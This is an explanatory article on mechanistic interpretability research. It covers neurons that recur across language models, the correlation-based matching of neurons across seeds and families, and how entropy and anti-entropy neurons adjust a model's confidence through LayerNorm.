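# Entropy neurons, attention-deactivation neurons and other functional features that recur across language models

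## Neurons, their roles, and what it means for one to recur across models

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and gives every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) a probability. The network contains many small units called neurons, which researchers have usually described by the text that activates them, such as French or commas. Some neurons are easier to understand by their effect on the rest of the network. Entropy neurons make the model more or less confident in its next token. Attention-deactivation neurons switch off components that fetch information from earlier in the text. Other neurons raise or lower the probability of a set of words, such as years or pronouns. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) describes all of these in small models built on the GPT-2 design, which OpenAI published in 2019.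 Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a network's behaviour from its internal computations, study whether the same kinds of neuron form in other language models.

### The path of one token

GPT-2 Small, for example, uses the transformer architecture, as nearly all current language models do. It has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and represents each input token as a vector of 768 numbers. Given the input "The bakery opened in", the model has to predict what follows "in", which might be a year, a month or a town.

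The model first looks up a vector for "in" and adds information about the token's position. This gives the initial value of the residual stream, the running vector for each token to which every layer adds its output. Because layers only add, the final vector is the starting vector plus the output of every component. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, treats this additive structure as central to the field because it lets researchers split a computation into the contributions of single components.

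Each layer has an attention part and a feed-forward part. The attention part consists of several heads, which move information between tokens. For "in", a head computes a query vector and compares it with a key vector for every token so far. A softmax turns the match scores into weights that sum to one. The head then averages the tokens' value vectors using those weights and adds a transformed version of the result to the stream at "in". One head might put most of its weight on "opened" and so carry the information that the sentence concerns an opening.

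The input usually starts with a special beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token, which has no content of its own. A head's attention weights must sum to one even when no token holds information useful to that head. In that case the weight often goes to the BOS token, which researchers then call an attention sink.

The feed-forward part, also called the multi-layer perceptron or MLP, works on each token's vector separately. Its formula is

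MLP(x) = W_out σ(W_in x + b_in) + b_out

where x is the normalised residual-stream vector, the W's are learned matrices and the b's are learned constants. A neuron is one unit in the middle of this formula. It has a row of W_in as its input weights, w_in, and a column of W_out as its output weights, w_out. The neuron multiplies w_in with x, adds its constant, and passes the sum through the function σ, which in GPT-2 lets large positive values through and squashes most negative ones to nearly zero. This gives a single number n, the neuron's activation, and the layer adds n times w_out to the stream. So the input weights decide when the neuron fires and the output weights decide what it adds.

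After the last layer the model normalises the vector once more. GPT-2 uses LayerNorm:

LN(x) = (x − m(x)) / √(Var(x) + ε) ⊙ γ + β

Here m(x) is the mean of the vector's entries, Var(x) is their variance, ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, and γ and β are learned adjustments to each entry (⊙ means multiplication entry by entry). The denominator is the normalisation scale, which grows with the size of the vector. Some newer models, including Meta's LLaMA series, use a simpler variant called RMSNorm, which leaves out the re-centring and the constant β but still rescales the vector (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024, *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*).

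The unembedding matrix W_U turns the normalised vector into one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. A softmax exponentiates the logits and divides each by their total, which yields the probabilities:

p = softmax(W_U LN(x))

Entropy measures how spread out these probabilities are. It is −Σ p log₂ p, summed over the vocabulary, and high entropy means low confidence. If only three tokens were possible after "in", with logits of 4, 2 and 0, the softmax would give them probabilities of 86.7, 11.7 and 1.6 per cent, an entropy of about 0.64 bits. Halving all three logits would change the probabilities to 66.5, 24.5 and 9.0 per cent and raise the entropy to about 1.20 bits, but the tokens would stay in the same order. A model can therefore become much less confident and still make the same prediction, and a neuron that causes this would appear to have no effect to anyone who checked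 only the top-ranked token.

The formulas also give a quick estimate of a neuron's effect on the output. The stream is a sum, so the neuron's share of the final vector is n times w_out. If the normalisation scale is fixed at s, and we set aside the learned adjustments (which researchers usually fold into W_U beforehand), this share adds (n/s) W_U w_out to the logits. The product W_U w_out, called the neuron's direct logit effect, has one entry per vocabulary token. A large positive entry means that the neuron raises that token's score when it fires. Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron in GPT-2 Medium whose direct logit effect is large for whole numbers between 1700 and 2050 and small for most other tokens. It evidently promotes years, so one would expect it to matter after text such as "The bakery opened in".

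The estimate ignores how later layers respond to the neuron, which is one reason Stolfo and colleagues studied neurons in the final layer. It also holds the normalisation scale constant, even though entropy neurons act largely by changing that scale.

### What a neuron detects and what it does

The two sets of weights let researchers describe the same neuron by what activates it or by how it affects later computation. To check that a neuron fires on French text, a researcher can run the model on a large corpus and see which tokens produce high activations. Checking that it lowers confidence in the next word requires following its output weights to the final probabilities or to later components. Gurnee and colleagues compare neurons described by their effects to motor neurons in an animal, which are easier to understand from the muscle they move than from the signals they receive. Here, a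 functional feature is a neuron or a learned direction in the residual stream that researchers identify by its effect on later computation and not only by the text that activates it.

These descriptions can apply to the same neuron. Every neuron that lowers confidence also fires on some texts and not on others. But a neuron's effect can be simple to describe even when its inputs are not. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a neuron in an image-recognition network that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, which no single label would cover.

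Polysemantic neurons led many researchers to look for better units. The most widely used tool for this is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separately trained network that approximates an activation vector h as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary D, so that h ≈ Dz and most entries of z are zero. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the size of z. Each unit of z is called a latent and has its own output direction, so researchers can ask the same questions about a latent as about a neuron. SAEs make comparison across models harder in one respect because, as *What, Where, and How* (2026) notes, the dictionaries of two models have no built-in correspondence.

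Researchers can form a hypothesis about what a unit does from its weights, then test it by ablation. They replace the unit's activation with zero, or with its average over many texts, run the rest of the model, and measure what changes, such as the model's loss (its average error in predicting the next token), the entropy, or the logit of one word. The choice of replacement matters because a neuron that is always somewhat active may contribute a steady amount that the rest of the network depends on. Setting the neuron to zero removes that amount too, while setting it to its average removes only the variation. Heads need a different method, and Stolfo and colleagues ablate a head by forcing it to attend only to the first token.

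If ablating a component has no effect, that is only weak evidence that the component is unimportant. Barez and colleagues point out that many behaviours depend on several redundant pathways, so a model may behave the same without a component it normally uses.

### The universality conjecture

The idea that such units recur across networks predates the work on language models. In 2020, Olah and colleagues made three claims about neural networks, which they called speculative. The third, known as universality, was that "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks". A circuit is a set of features together with the weights that connect them.

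Their evidence came from vision models, and they described it as anecdotal. Detectors for curves, and for boundaries between coarse and fine texture, had appeared in AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and a residual network, which are image classifiers with different designs. Some low-level features had also formed in networks trained on photographs of places instead of the usual ImageNet collection, but they did not know whether these early-layer features were typical. They said correlated activity is not enough to show that two features are the same, because a detector for fur and a detector for dog bodies will often fire together. Better evidence would involve characterising several features in detail, showing that the same features form in many models, and then showing that the same pattern of weights connects them.

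Explaining a single neuron properly can take weeks. If the conjecture holds, that work carries over to the next model, and researchers could compile a kind of periodic table of features to consult for each new model. If it is mostly false, Olah and colleagues thought the field would have to concentrate on a handful of important models and hope that they stop changing every year. They also considered it possible that some lessons transfer and others do not. Research since 2020 has not produced a clean answer at either extreme, and one seems unlikely.

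### Four levels of universality

Part of the difficulty is that "the same" can mean several things. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that researchers rarely separate these meanings. Gurnee and colleagues distinguish four levels.

| Level | What two networks have in common | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | Outputs for given inputs | Both make the same next-token predictions |
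| Algorithmic | The steps of the computation | Transformers trained to sort strings all learn the same sorting algorithm |
| Representational | The information in their internal vectors | Every network encodes a token's absolute position in the text |
| Implementation | The specialised job of individual components | Both contain induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and favour whatever followed it |

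Agreement at any level can range from exact equivalence to loose resemblance, and agreement at one level does not guarantee agreement at another. Research on modular addition illustrates this. The task is to compute the remainder of a + b after division by a fixed number n, which is simple enough for researchers to work out how the trained network does it. Zhong and colleagues reported in 2023 that networks trained on the same data learn entirely different circuits for the task, which looked like a counterexample to universality. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) disputes that reading and concludes that the universality conjecture may be true after all. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* argues that the networks share a high-level algorithm but differ in the lower-level mechanisms that implement it. If so, a yes-or-no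 verdict on universality would be misleading.

Barez and colleagues make a broader distinction between "weak" universality, in which algorithms and computational patterns recur across models, and "strong" universality, in which internal representations converge on a shared form. They find support for the weak claim and less for the strong one, and the similarity scores used as evidence for the strong claim have proved fragile.

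Claims about neurons are claims about implementation, and whether a neuron counts as recurring across models can depend on whether it is described by its activations or by its effect. Two models might each contain a neuron that lowers confidence, but the two neurons might fire on quite different texts. Searching for matching activations would miss this pair, while searching by effect could find it.

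Comparing neurons by their effects also avoids a problem with comparing their weights. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) reports that two training runs learn matching features only up to a rotation: the directions in one model's residual stream line up with those in the other after the whole space is rotated. The evidence comes from two very small models, a two-layer transformer and the 70-million-parameter Pythia model. If this holds more widely, comparing the raw output weights of two neurons number by number is pointless. Their direct logit effects can still be compared, because the rotation changes both W_U and w_out, and the two changes cancel in the product, whose entries correspond to tokens in the vocabulary that the models share.

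### How two models can differ

Anyone who claims that a neuron recurs across models also has to specify what varied between them. The smallest change is usually the seed, which fixes the random values a network starts from. Two runs with the same architecture, data and training recipe but different seeds can still end up with different weights. Gurnee and colleagues compared models that differed only in seed to get a rough bound on recurrence, because if a neuron doesn't recur across seeds, we should not expect it in a model that differs in more ways.

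Size is a larger change, and architecture can be larger still. Many recent models replace the simple MLP with a gated version in which each neuron has two sets of input weights. Mixture-of-experts models divide the MLP into separate blocks and use only some of them for each token. In such models, identifying the unit that corresponds to a GPT-2 neuron takes some care. Models can also differ in the amount, order and content of their training data, and in their optimiser, regularisation and any later fine-tuning. Models from different developers usually differ in most of these ways at once and often use different sets of tokens, so their output scores don't correspond one to one.

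Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, tested what recurs under milder changes, such as a new random seed or a different model size. He took nine seeds of each of four Pythia models, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, and tracked the attention heads that attend to the immediately preceding token. In nearly all of the models, such heads emerged after about a thousand training steps (roughly two billion tokens). Larger models developed them earlier and more strongly. The heads' positions in the network were much less consistent, so a researcher could find them across models by looking for the behaviour, but not by looking for a fixed position such as head 3 of layer 2. Trott notes that he measured where the heads attend, which does not yet establish what they do for the model.

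### Four checks on a claim of recurrence

A convincing claim about these neurons has to pass four checks. Stolfo and colleagues' work on entropy neurons comes close to a template for these checks.

Researchers first need to select candidates by applying a stated criterion, such as a particular pattern in the output weights, to every neuron in a layer or model. Otherwise, a striking example may be only the best of the many thousands of neurons they examined.

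Researchers must then show that ablating the neuron changes the entropy through the proposed mechanism, since ablating many other neurons will also change it a little. Blocking that mechanism should remove most of the effect. Stolfo and colleagues tested this by holding the normalisation scale fixed while they ablated a neuron, and they ran the same test on 100 randomly chosen neurons for comparison. Without such a comparison, it is hard to know how large an effect is unusual.

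Researchers most often omit the check on natural use. They can force a neuron to a high value and watch the entropy rise, but the neuron may seldom reach that value on ordinary text, or may reach it only where the change makes no difference. Gurnee and colleagues noted this limitation in their own experiments with entropy neurons. They also found that raising the activation sometimes lowered the entropy, the opposite of what they expected. To test natural use, researchers can measure the neuron's activations on real text and how the predictions change when they remove those activations. Barez and colleagues list completeness, meaning how much of a behaviour the neuron accounts for, as a separate criterion. A neuron could pass every check here and still explain only a small part of how a model regulates its confidence.

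Finally, researchers have to repeat the result in another model. How broad a claim the repetition supports depends on how the models differ. Finding a neuron type in five seeds of GPT-2 Small supports a claim about that architecture and training recipe. Finding the same type in LLaMA2 7B supports a much broader claim, because that model has different normalisation, vocabulary and training data, and more than fifty times as many parameters. This holds only if the researchers repeated the tests of mechanism and natural use there, as well as the search for candidates.

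## Matching neurons across models by what activates them

The most direct way to look for recurring neurons is to run several models on the same text and see which of their neurons fire together. Gurnee and colleagues searched for universal neurons this way. The method doesn't require a prior idea of what a neuron might be for, so it can find unexpected kinds. But it compares only what makes neurons fire, not how they affect the rest of the model.

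### The matching procedure

Gurnee and colleagues studied five GPT-2 Medium models, labeled a to e, that differ only in their random seed. Each model has 98,304 neurons, in 24 layers of 4,096. They ran the models on 100 million tokens from the Pile, a public collection of text that includes Wikipedia articles, computer code and medical abstracts. They left out padding, line breaks and the beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token.

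They then compared every neuron in model a with every neuron in each of the other four models, using the Pearson correlation:

ρ(i, j) = E[(v_i − μ_i)(v_j − μ_j)] / (σ_i σ_j)

Here v_i is the activation of neuron i on a token, μ_i and σ_i are its mean and standard deviation, and E is the average over all tokens. The correlation is 1 if the two activations rise and fall in exact proportion and 0 if they have no linear relation. Each pair of models requires about 9.7 billion of these correlations. Storing the activations of two models would have taken 36 petabytes, so the researchers kept only the running totals needed to compute the correlations: the sum and the sum of squares for each neuron, and the sum of products for each pair of neurons.

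For each neuron in model a, they kept the best match in each other model and averaged the four correlations. That average is hard to interpret by itself. The best of 98,304 candidates may correlate fairly well with a neuron even if none does the same job. Both might respond to something as broad as formal prose, for instance. Two models could also hold the same information but divide it among their neurons differently.

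Gurnee and colleagues therefore repeated the search against a scrambled version of each other model. They multiplied each layer's activations by a random matrix, which amounts roughly to a rotation, so that every scrambled unit was a random mixture of all the neurons in the layer. Together the mixtures carry much the same information as the layer, but none of them corresponds to a single neuron. If a neuron in model a matches some mixture as well as it matches any real neuron, the match is no evidence that the two models share an individual neuron. The excess correlation is what remains after subtracting this baseline:

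excess(i) = average over the other models of [best ρ with a real neuron − best ρ with a scrambled unit]

For example, suppose a hypothetical neuron's best matches in models b, c, d and e have correlations of 0.82, 0.79, 0.85 and 0.74, which average 0.80. If its best matches among the scrambled units average 0.25, its excess correlation is 0.55. This is above the threshold of 0.5, so the neuron counts as universal. If that baseline were 0.35, its excess correlation would be 0.45 and it would not count as universal.

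There is some reason to expect real neurons to match better than the mixtures. The function σ acts on each neuron separately, and Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) note in *Neurons in Large Language Models* that this encourages features to line up with single neurons. No such function acts on the individual entries of the residual stream, and they match much less well. *SharedSAE* (2026) reports a median best correlation of only 0.14 (ignoring sign) between residual-stream entries of different models.

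### Between one and five per cent

In GPT-2 Medium, 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons (1.27 per cent, though the paper's text gives 1.23) had an excess correlation above 0.5. The share was 1.26 per cent in Pythia-160M and 4.16 per cent in GPT-2 Small. These shares are low for models that differ only in their random seed, and Gurnee and colleagues treat them as further evidence that the individual neuron is the wrong unit for explaining most of what a network does.

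Universal neurons with a close match in one of the four models usually had a close match in all of them. For each neuron, the researchers compared its best match in the most similar model with its best match in the least similar one, and the gap averaged 0.105 among universal neurons. Matching neurons also tended to be at similar depths in their networks.

The figure for GPT-2 Small is harder to explain. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that larger models may have fewer universal neurons. But Pythia-160M has as many neurons as GPT-2 Small (12 layers of 3,072), and its share of universal neurons is less than a third as large, so size can't be the whole explanation. GPT-2 Small also has more universal neurons than GPT-2 Medium in absolute terms, about 1,530 against 1,253. The researchers left the question open because answering it would require several seeds of larger models.

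### What universal neurons respond to

Universal neurons differ from others in the same layer in ways that suggest each responds to something specific. Their input constants are strongly negative, which keeps them inactive on most tokens. Their values before the function σ are usually negative and occasionally very positive, so the distribution has high skew (it is lopsided) and high kurtosis (it has heavy tails). Other neurons mostly have a skew near 0 and a kurtosis near 3, like a normal distribution, which is roughly what a sum of many unrelated signals would produce. Universal neurons also have large weights, which the training recipe penalises, so they presumably reduce the model's loss by enough to offset the penalty.

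To find out what the neurons respond to, Gurnee and colleagues inspected many of them by hand and then wrote several hundred automated tests. Each test gives every token a yes or no label, such as whether it contains a digit. The score is the proportion of the variance in a neuron's activation that the label accounts for:

score = 1 − [(1 − β) Var(v | no) + β Var(v | yes)] / Var(v)

where β is the fraction of tokens with a yes label. A score of 1 means that the label fully determines the activation, and a score of 0 means that knowing the label is no help. The tests and the inspection by hand produced six main families, with layers counted from 0.

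| Family | What makes the neuron fire | Further findings |
|---|---|---|
| Single-word (unigram) | One particular word or piece of a word | The most common family, mainly in the first two layers |
| Alphabet | A single letter and, more weakly, tokens that begin with it | Present for 18 of the 26 English letters |
| Previous-token | A property of the preceding token, such as containing a comma | Most often in layers 4 to 6 |
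| Position | The token's place in the input, whatever the text | Concentrated in layers 0 to 2 |
| Syntax | Grammatical features such as negation, plurals and verb forms | Spread through the network |
| Topic | A subject or kind of text, such as places in Japan or medical abstracts | Hard to test for automatically, so many probably remain unlabelled |

The single-word neurons are a little surprising, because a token's starting vector already identifies it. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that this vector may be too small to hold all the relevant information about the token, and that the early neurons in effect extend it. Some of these neurons respond differently to the same letters depending on whether the letters form a whole word, begin one or fall inside one. In the later layers, almost all universal neurons also have a recognisable effect on the output, raising or lowering the scores of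 particular sets of tokens.

### Universal neurons during training

Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, measured how the share of universal neurons changes during training. They ran five GPT-2 Small models on 5 million tokens, using checkpoints at 100,000, 200,000 and 300,000 steps (a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way through training). The share rose from 4.74 per cent to 5.56 and then 5.71 per cent. These figures are not directly comparable with the earlier 4.16 per cent, because Nandan and colleagues scored each neuron against one other model at a time instead of averaging its excess over four.

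Most of the increase had happened before the first measurement, so the measurements show only that universal neurons emerged somewhere in the first quarter of training. The attention heads that Trott tracked in Pythia models formed after about a thousand steps. Testing whether universal neurons form that quickly would require much earlier checkpoints.

Over 80 per cent of the neurons that were universal at one checkpoint remained universal at a later one. The figure was above 90 per cent in the last two of the 12 layers and lowest in the layers just before the middle. This measure only records whether a neuron is classed as universal at each checkpoint. A neuron whose excess correlation slipped from 0.51 to 0.49 would count as lost even though it had hardly changed. A neuron would also count as persistent if it came to respond to different text and matched a new partner.

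Nandan and colleagues also set the outputs of all universal neurons to zero. This substantially increased the loss and the KL divergence, which measures how far the new next-token probabilities depart from the original ones. Zeroing all the non-universal neurons changed the predictions very little at any of the three checkpoints.

Taken at face value, that means a model can lose about 94 per cent of its neurons and behave almost as before. This is hard to reconcile with how much of a transformer's computation passes through its MLP layers, and Nandan and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy. Someone should repeat the experiment before anyone relies on the result. Preferably, the repeat would replace activations with their averages as well as with zero, and compare the universal neurons with equally large random sets of other neurons from the same layers.

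Ablating universal neurons one layer at a time had by far the largest effect in the first layer, a narrower result that is easier to accept. This fits the suggestion that many early neurons complete the description of the current token, since every later layer would then depend on them.

### Token and position neurons in the OPT models

Researchers can also look for the same kind of neuron in several models without matching individual neurons. Voita and colleagues did this in OPT, a series of Meta models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. OPT uses an activation function called ReLU, which outputs zero unless its input is positive, so each neuron is either on or off for a given token.

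Voita and colleagues counted a neuron as a token detector if a group of one to five tokens accounted for at least 95 per cent of its activations and the neuron fired at least 95 per cent of the times each of those tokens appeared. The 66-billion-parameter model had 5,351 token detectors, and larger models generally had more than smaller ones. The tokens in a group were usually variants of one word, such as "weather" with and without a capital letter. Detectors in different layers mostly covered different tokens. No layer of the largest model covered more than about 1,500 tokens, but together the layers covered over 10,000. They found the same patterns for sequences of two and three tokens, with an even wider gap between small and large models.

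In over 80 per cent of the token detectors, the output weights pointed away from the tokens that made the neuron fire. One neuron fires on "weather", lowers the score of "weather" and raises the scores of "patterns" and "conditions". The model therefore removes information about the current token while it builds a prediction of the next one. Before this study, the usual view was that later additions to the residual stream outweighed the current token.

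Position neurons changed more with model size. Voita and colleagues selected neurons whose on-or-off state had high mutual information with the token's position, meaning that the position helps to predict whether the neuron fires. In the smaller models, the most common kind was oscillatory, switching on and off over successive ranges of positions. Ten of these in the second layer of the 125-million-parameter model together covered all 2,048 positions, and none was redundant. The models with 6.7 billion parameters or more had no oscillatory neurons. Their position neurons followed broader patterns, such as never firing beyond a certain point in the text.

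Voita and colleagues also trained their own 125-million-parameter model and found oscillatory neurons after 300,000 batches but not after 50,000 or 150,000. Gurnee and colleagues applied the same mutual-information test to GPT-2 and again found position neurons with a variety of patterns. Position neurons therefore recur in two model series, but their form can depend on a model's size and how long it has trained.

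The 350-million-parameter OPT model was an exception to the general pattern. It applies LayerNorm after each attention and MLP block, while the other OPT models apply it before. It had position neurons, but its early neurons were not tied to small groups of tokens as they were in the other models. Moving the normalisation step is a small change compared with the differences between developers' models, but it may have been enough to remove this type of neuron.

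The OPT results also show that correlation matching cannot assess neurons that never fire. In the first half of most of these networks, many neurons never fired on more than 20 million tokens of varied text. In some layers of the largest model, over 70 per cent of neurons were dead in this sense. A dead neuron's activation has a standard deviation of zero, so its correlation with any other neuron is undefined. Including these untestable neurons in the total lowers the share counted as universal.

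### Matching across families and sizes

Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the 0.5 threshold is arbitrary. The "1–5%" figure depends on the models, but the choice of threshold also has a large effect. In the GPT-2 Small models at 300,000 steps, Nandan and colleagues found that 11.33 per cent of neurons passed a threshold of 0.4 and 2.41 per cent passed 0.6.

Two models from different developers may also have tokenisers that split the same sentence at different points, so their activations have no common set of positions to correlate. Gurnee and colleagues compared models only within the same family, partly for this reason.

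Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, avoided both problems. They split the text only where both tokenisers do, and averaged each neuron's activations within each span. Instead of using a threshold, they counted two neurons as a match if each was the other's most correlated neuron. They then matched neurons between models of similar size from the GPT-2, Pythia, OPT and Qwen2.5 families, from about 100 million to 30 billion parameters, using roughly 10 million tokens per comparison.

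The number of matched neurons grew with model size but more slowly than the total number of neurons, roughly as the total raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7. At that rate, a model with ten times as many neurons has about three to five times as many matched ones, so their share falls by half or more. This partly answers the question Gurnee and colleagues left open, since larger models seem to have more shared neurons but a smaller proportion of them. The two studies use different criteria, though, and a mutual best match can be weak. To check whether chance produced the trend, Dravid and colleagues ran the same procedure on untrained networks and found very few matches and no steady growth with size.

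They explain the slow growth with a simple model of how a network might allocate its neurons. Suppose that the r-th most important feature has importance r^(−β), with β greater than 1, and that s_r measures how cleanly a single neuron isolates it. A network with N neurons has a limited budget for isolating features and chooses the s_r to

maximise Σ r^(−β) log(1 + s_r), subject to Σ s_r ≤ κN

where κ is a constant. The logarithm means that making an already clean neuron cleaner brings less and less benefit. In the solution, s_r = (r₀/r)^β − 1 up to a cutoff rank r₀, and zero beyond it. Fitting the budget makes r₀ grow in proportion to N^(1/β), which is slower than N itself. Features well inside the cutoff get clean neurons that can match across models. The rest share neurons in mixtures that differ from one network to the next.

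The observed growth is a weak test of this explanation because β can be set to fit it. But the explanation also predicts that only matched neurons should become more selective as networks grow. In Pythia, Dravid and colleagues found that the output weights of matched neurons concentrated on smaller sets of tokens in larger models, while those of other neurons did not.

They also used a matched neuron in Pythia-6.9B to pick out JavaScript from code in several programming languages. It scored 0.98 on F1, a measure that accounts for both missed items and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. An unmatched neuron that also fired on JavaScript scored 0.09. This is a single case, but it supports the view that matching is useful for finding interpretable neurons, even if it finds only a small part of the network's computation.

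### What activation matching gets wrong

Computation remains a serious limit, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of neurons. The largest models that Dravid and colleagues compared have about 2 million neurons each, which gives around 4 trillion pairs, some 400 times as many as for two GPT-2 Medium models. Gurnee and colleagues suggest comparing only neurons in nearby layers, since the best matches tend to be at similar depths. This would greatly reduce computation but would miss any neuron whose counterpart is much earlier or later in the other network.

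Near-duplicates can inflate the count of universal neurons. Gurnee and colleagues found many groups of universal neurons that seemed to respond to the same thing, including 105 neurons for the BOS token. Their procedure lets several neurons in model a match the same neuron in model b, so the 1,253 universal neurons do not represent 1,253 distinct functions. Few of the near-duplicates have nearly identical weights. They may respond alike to common inputs and differently to rare ones, or each may give a slightly noisy signal that the model averages. Requiring mutual best matches can undercount universal neurons. If both models have several neurons for the same word, some of them may be left out because another neuron in the group is a slightly better match.

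A close match doesn't show that two neurons have the same effect. Neurons in two models could both fire on "weather", but one might raise the score of "forecast" while the other mainly removes information about the current token. The search also misses neurons that have the same effect but fire on different text.

By comparing each neuron's input and output weights, Gurnee and colleagues found a pattern that activation matching misses. In GPT-2 Small, GPT-2 Medium and Pythia-160M, almost all the neurons that fire very frequently have output weights pointing nearly opposite to their input weights. When such a neuron fires, it subtracts from the residual stream something close to the direction that activated it. These neurons, which are mostly in the first quarter of the network, do not count as universal because they have low excess correlation.

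## Finding entropy neurons and testing how they work

Gurnee and colleagues also found the entropy neurons by comparing weights instead of activations. They examined the neurons with the largest weights in one of their GPT-2 Medium models. Weight decay steadily shrinks every weight during training, so neurons that kept large weights seemed promising. Most of them were fairly uninteresting and fired mainly on the BOS token. The 15th largest, L23.945 (neuron 945 in layer 23, the last layer when counting from 0), was much more unusual because its direct effect on the logits had the lowest variance across the vocabulary of any neuron in the model.

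The variance matters because adding the same number to every logit does not change the probabilities. Logits of 4, 2 and 0 give exactly the same probabilities as logits of 7, 5 and 3. A neuron whose direct logit effect had zero variance would not change the predictions through that direct effect, and L23.945 came close to that. A neuron in an earlier layer might still affect the predictions through later layers. But only the final LayerNorm and the unembedding matrix come after layer 23, so it was hard to see why training had kept such large weights for this neuron.

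Katz and Belinkov (2023) had already found similar neurons using *VISIT*, their tool for drawing GPT-2's computation as a graph. In graphs for GPT-2 Medium, they noticed neurons that were active on almost every prompt. They checked this with 100 factual prompts such as "The capital of Norway is". In each of layers 18 to 23, at least one of the 4,096 neurons ranked among the layer's 100 most active more than 85 per cent of the time. These neurons had exceptionally large output weights, but converting those weights into a probability distribution over the vocabulary gave a result closer to uniform than for a typical neuron. Katz and Belinkov called them regularization neurons and suggested that they add a roughly constant bias to the residual stream.

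That was a guess, since Katz and Belinkov ran no ablations. Ablation can distinguish it from the idea that the neurons regulate confidence. Replacing a neuron's activation with its average would change nothing if the activation were constant, but it should change the predictions if the neuron regulates confidence, because the activation would then have to vary from token to token. Ablations in the final layer have since favoured the idea that the neurons regulate confidence. These results don't establish what the neurons in layers 18 to 22 do, because those neurons can also act through the layers above them.

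### How a longer vector lowers confidence

Gurnee and colleagues proposed that L23.945 works through the final LayerNorm. The normalisation scale is almost exactly the length of the re-centred residual-stream vector divided by √d, where d is the number of entries. Dividing by this scale gives every vector the same length, √d, which is about 27.7 in GPT-2 Small, where d is 768. If one part of the vector grows, LayerNorm therefore shrinks the other parts.

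Suppose that the vector consists of two perpendicular parts. The unembedding matrix W_U turns one part, v, into logits and maps the other part, u, almost to zero. Setting aside LayerNorm's learned adjustments,

logits ≈ √d · W_U v / √(|v|² + |u|²)

where |v| and |u| are the lengths of the two parts. The hidden part u appears only in the denominator, so it can't favour any particular token, but it does make all the logits smaller.

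For example, let v have length 10 and let u start at zero. If a neuron adds a hidden part of length 17.3, the whole vector's length doubles to √(100 + 299), or about 20, so the logits halve. In the bakery example, halving logits of 4, 2 and 0 raised the entropy from 0.64 to 1.20 bits (0.44 to 0.83 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms) without changing the order of the tokens. Gurnee and colleagues compare this to raising the temperature, a setting that also divides every logit by the same number. Users adjust it to make generated text more random.

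The effect grows slowly at first. A hidden part of length 5 would lengthen the vector only from 10 to 11.2 and shrink the logits by about a tenth. A neuron that works this way needs a large output to have much effect, which would explain the large weights.

To test the idea, Gurnee and colleagues fixed the activation of L23.945 at a series of values and did the same with 20 random neurons from the last two layers. As they raised the activation of L23.945, the normalisation scale increased sharply and the entropy rose, while the rank of the correct next token mostly stayed the same. The loss went up or down depending on whether the model had initially been too unsure or too confident. The comparison group excluded neurons in the top tenth for weight size or the bottom tenth for logit variance, so the experiment shows that L23.945 differs from an ordinary neuron but can't separate the effect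 of its weights' size from the effect of their direction.

### Anti-entropy neurons

Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron with the opposite effect, L22.2882, one layer earlier in the same model. Its output weights are also large and point almost opposite to those of L23.945, with a cosine similarity of −0.886 (exactly opposite directions would give −1). Forcing its activation up reduced the normalisation scale and the average entropy, so they called it an anti-entropy neuron. They found a more extreme pair in one of their GPT-2 Small models. They suggested that a model may maintain one or more general directions for uncertainty, with some neurons increasing uncertainty and others reducing it.

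It may seem odd that adding a hidden vector could ever shorten the stream. It can do so only by cancelling something that is already there. Let a be the amount already present along the hidden direction and b the amount the neuron adds. The new length is √(|v|² + (a + b)²), which can be larger or smaller than before. With |v| fixed at 10, some invented values show the possibilities:

| Already present (a) | Neuron adds (b) | Length before and after | Logits multiplied by |
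|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10.0, then 11.2 | 0.9 |
| 0 | 17.3 | 10.0, then 20.0 | 0.5 |
| 17.3 | −17.3 | 20.0, then 10.0 | 2.0 |
| −17.3 | 10 | 20.0, then 12.4 | 1.6 |

An anti-entropy neuron corresponds to a = 17.3 and b = −17.3. Raising L22.2882 reduced the scale on average, so the residual stream probably tends to contain a component along the direction of L23.945 before layer 23 adds anything.

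Raising the entropy neuron's activation sometimes lowered the entropy, which Gurnee and colleagues took as a sign that the true mechanism may be more complicated. The same arithmetic may explain the drop. If the stream already contained a large component in the opposite direction, as in the last row of the table, raising the activation would first cancel that component, making the model more confident until the cancellation was complete.

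LayerNorm's constant β could also be responsible. LayerNorm adds β after the division, so β contributes the same amount to the logits at any scale. As the scale grows, the probabilities approach the distribution β would produce alone, which may not be uniform. If the model's prediction were already flatter than that distribution, a larger scale could sharpen it. β can also change the order of tokens whose logits are close. Gurnee and colleagues did not trace the individual cases, so both explanations are conjectures.

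### Finding the neurons from their weights

Stolfo and colleagues turned the puzzle of L23.945 into a search procedure, which they first applied to the last layer of GPT-2 Small. They looked for a large output-weight vector combined with a low value of

LogitVar(w_out) = Var[ W_U w_out / (‖W_U‖ ‖w_out‖) ]

The variance is taken over the vocabulary. ‖w_out‖ is the length of the neuron's output weights, and ‖W_U‖ is, for each token, the length of that token's row in W_U. Dividing by both lengths turns each token's entry into a cosine similarity between −1 and 1. Without this division, neurons with large output weights would tend to have a large variance because of their size alone, and the search would miss the neurons it was meant to find. When the researchers plotted ‖w_out‖ against the variance, a small group of neurons had unusually large output weights and low variance. They chose six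 of these to study.

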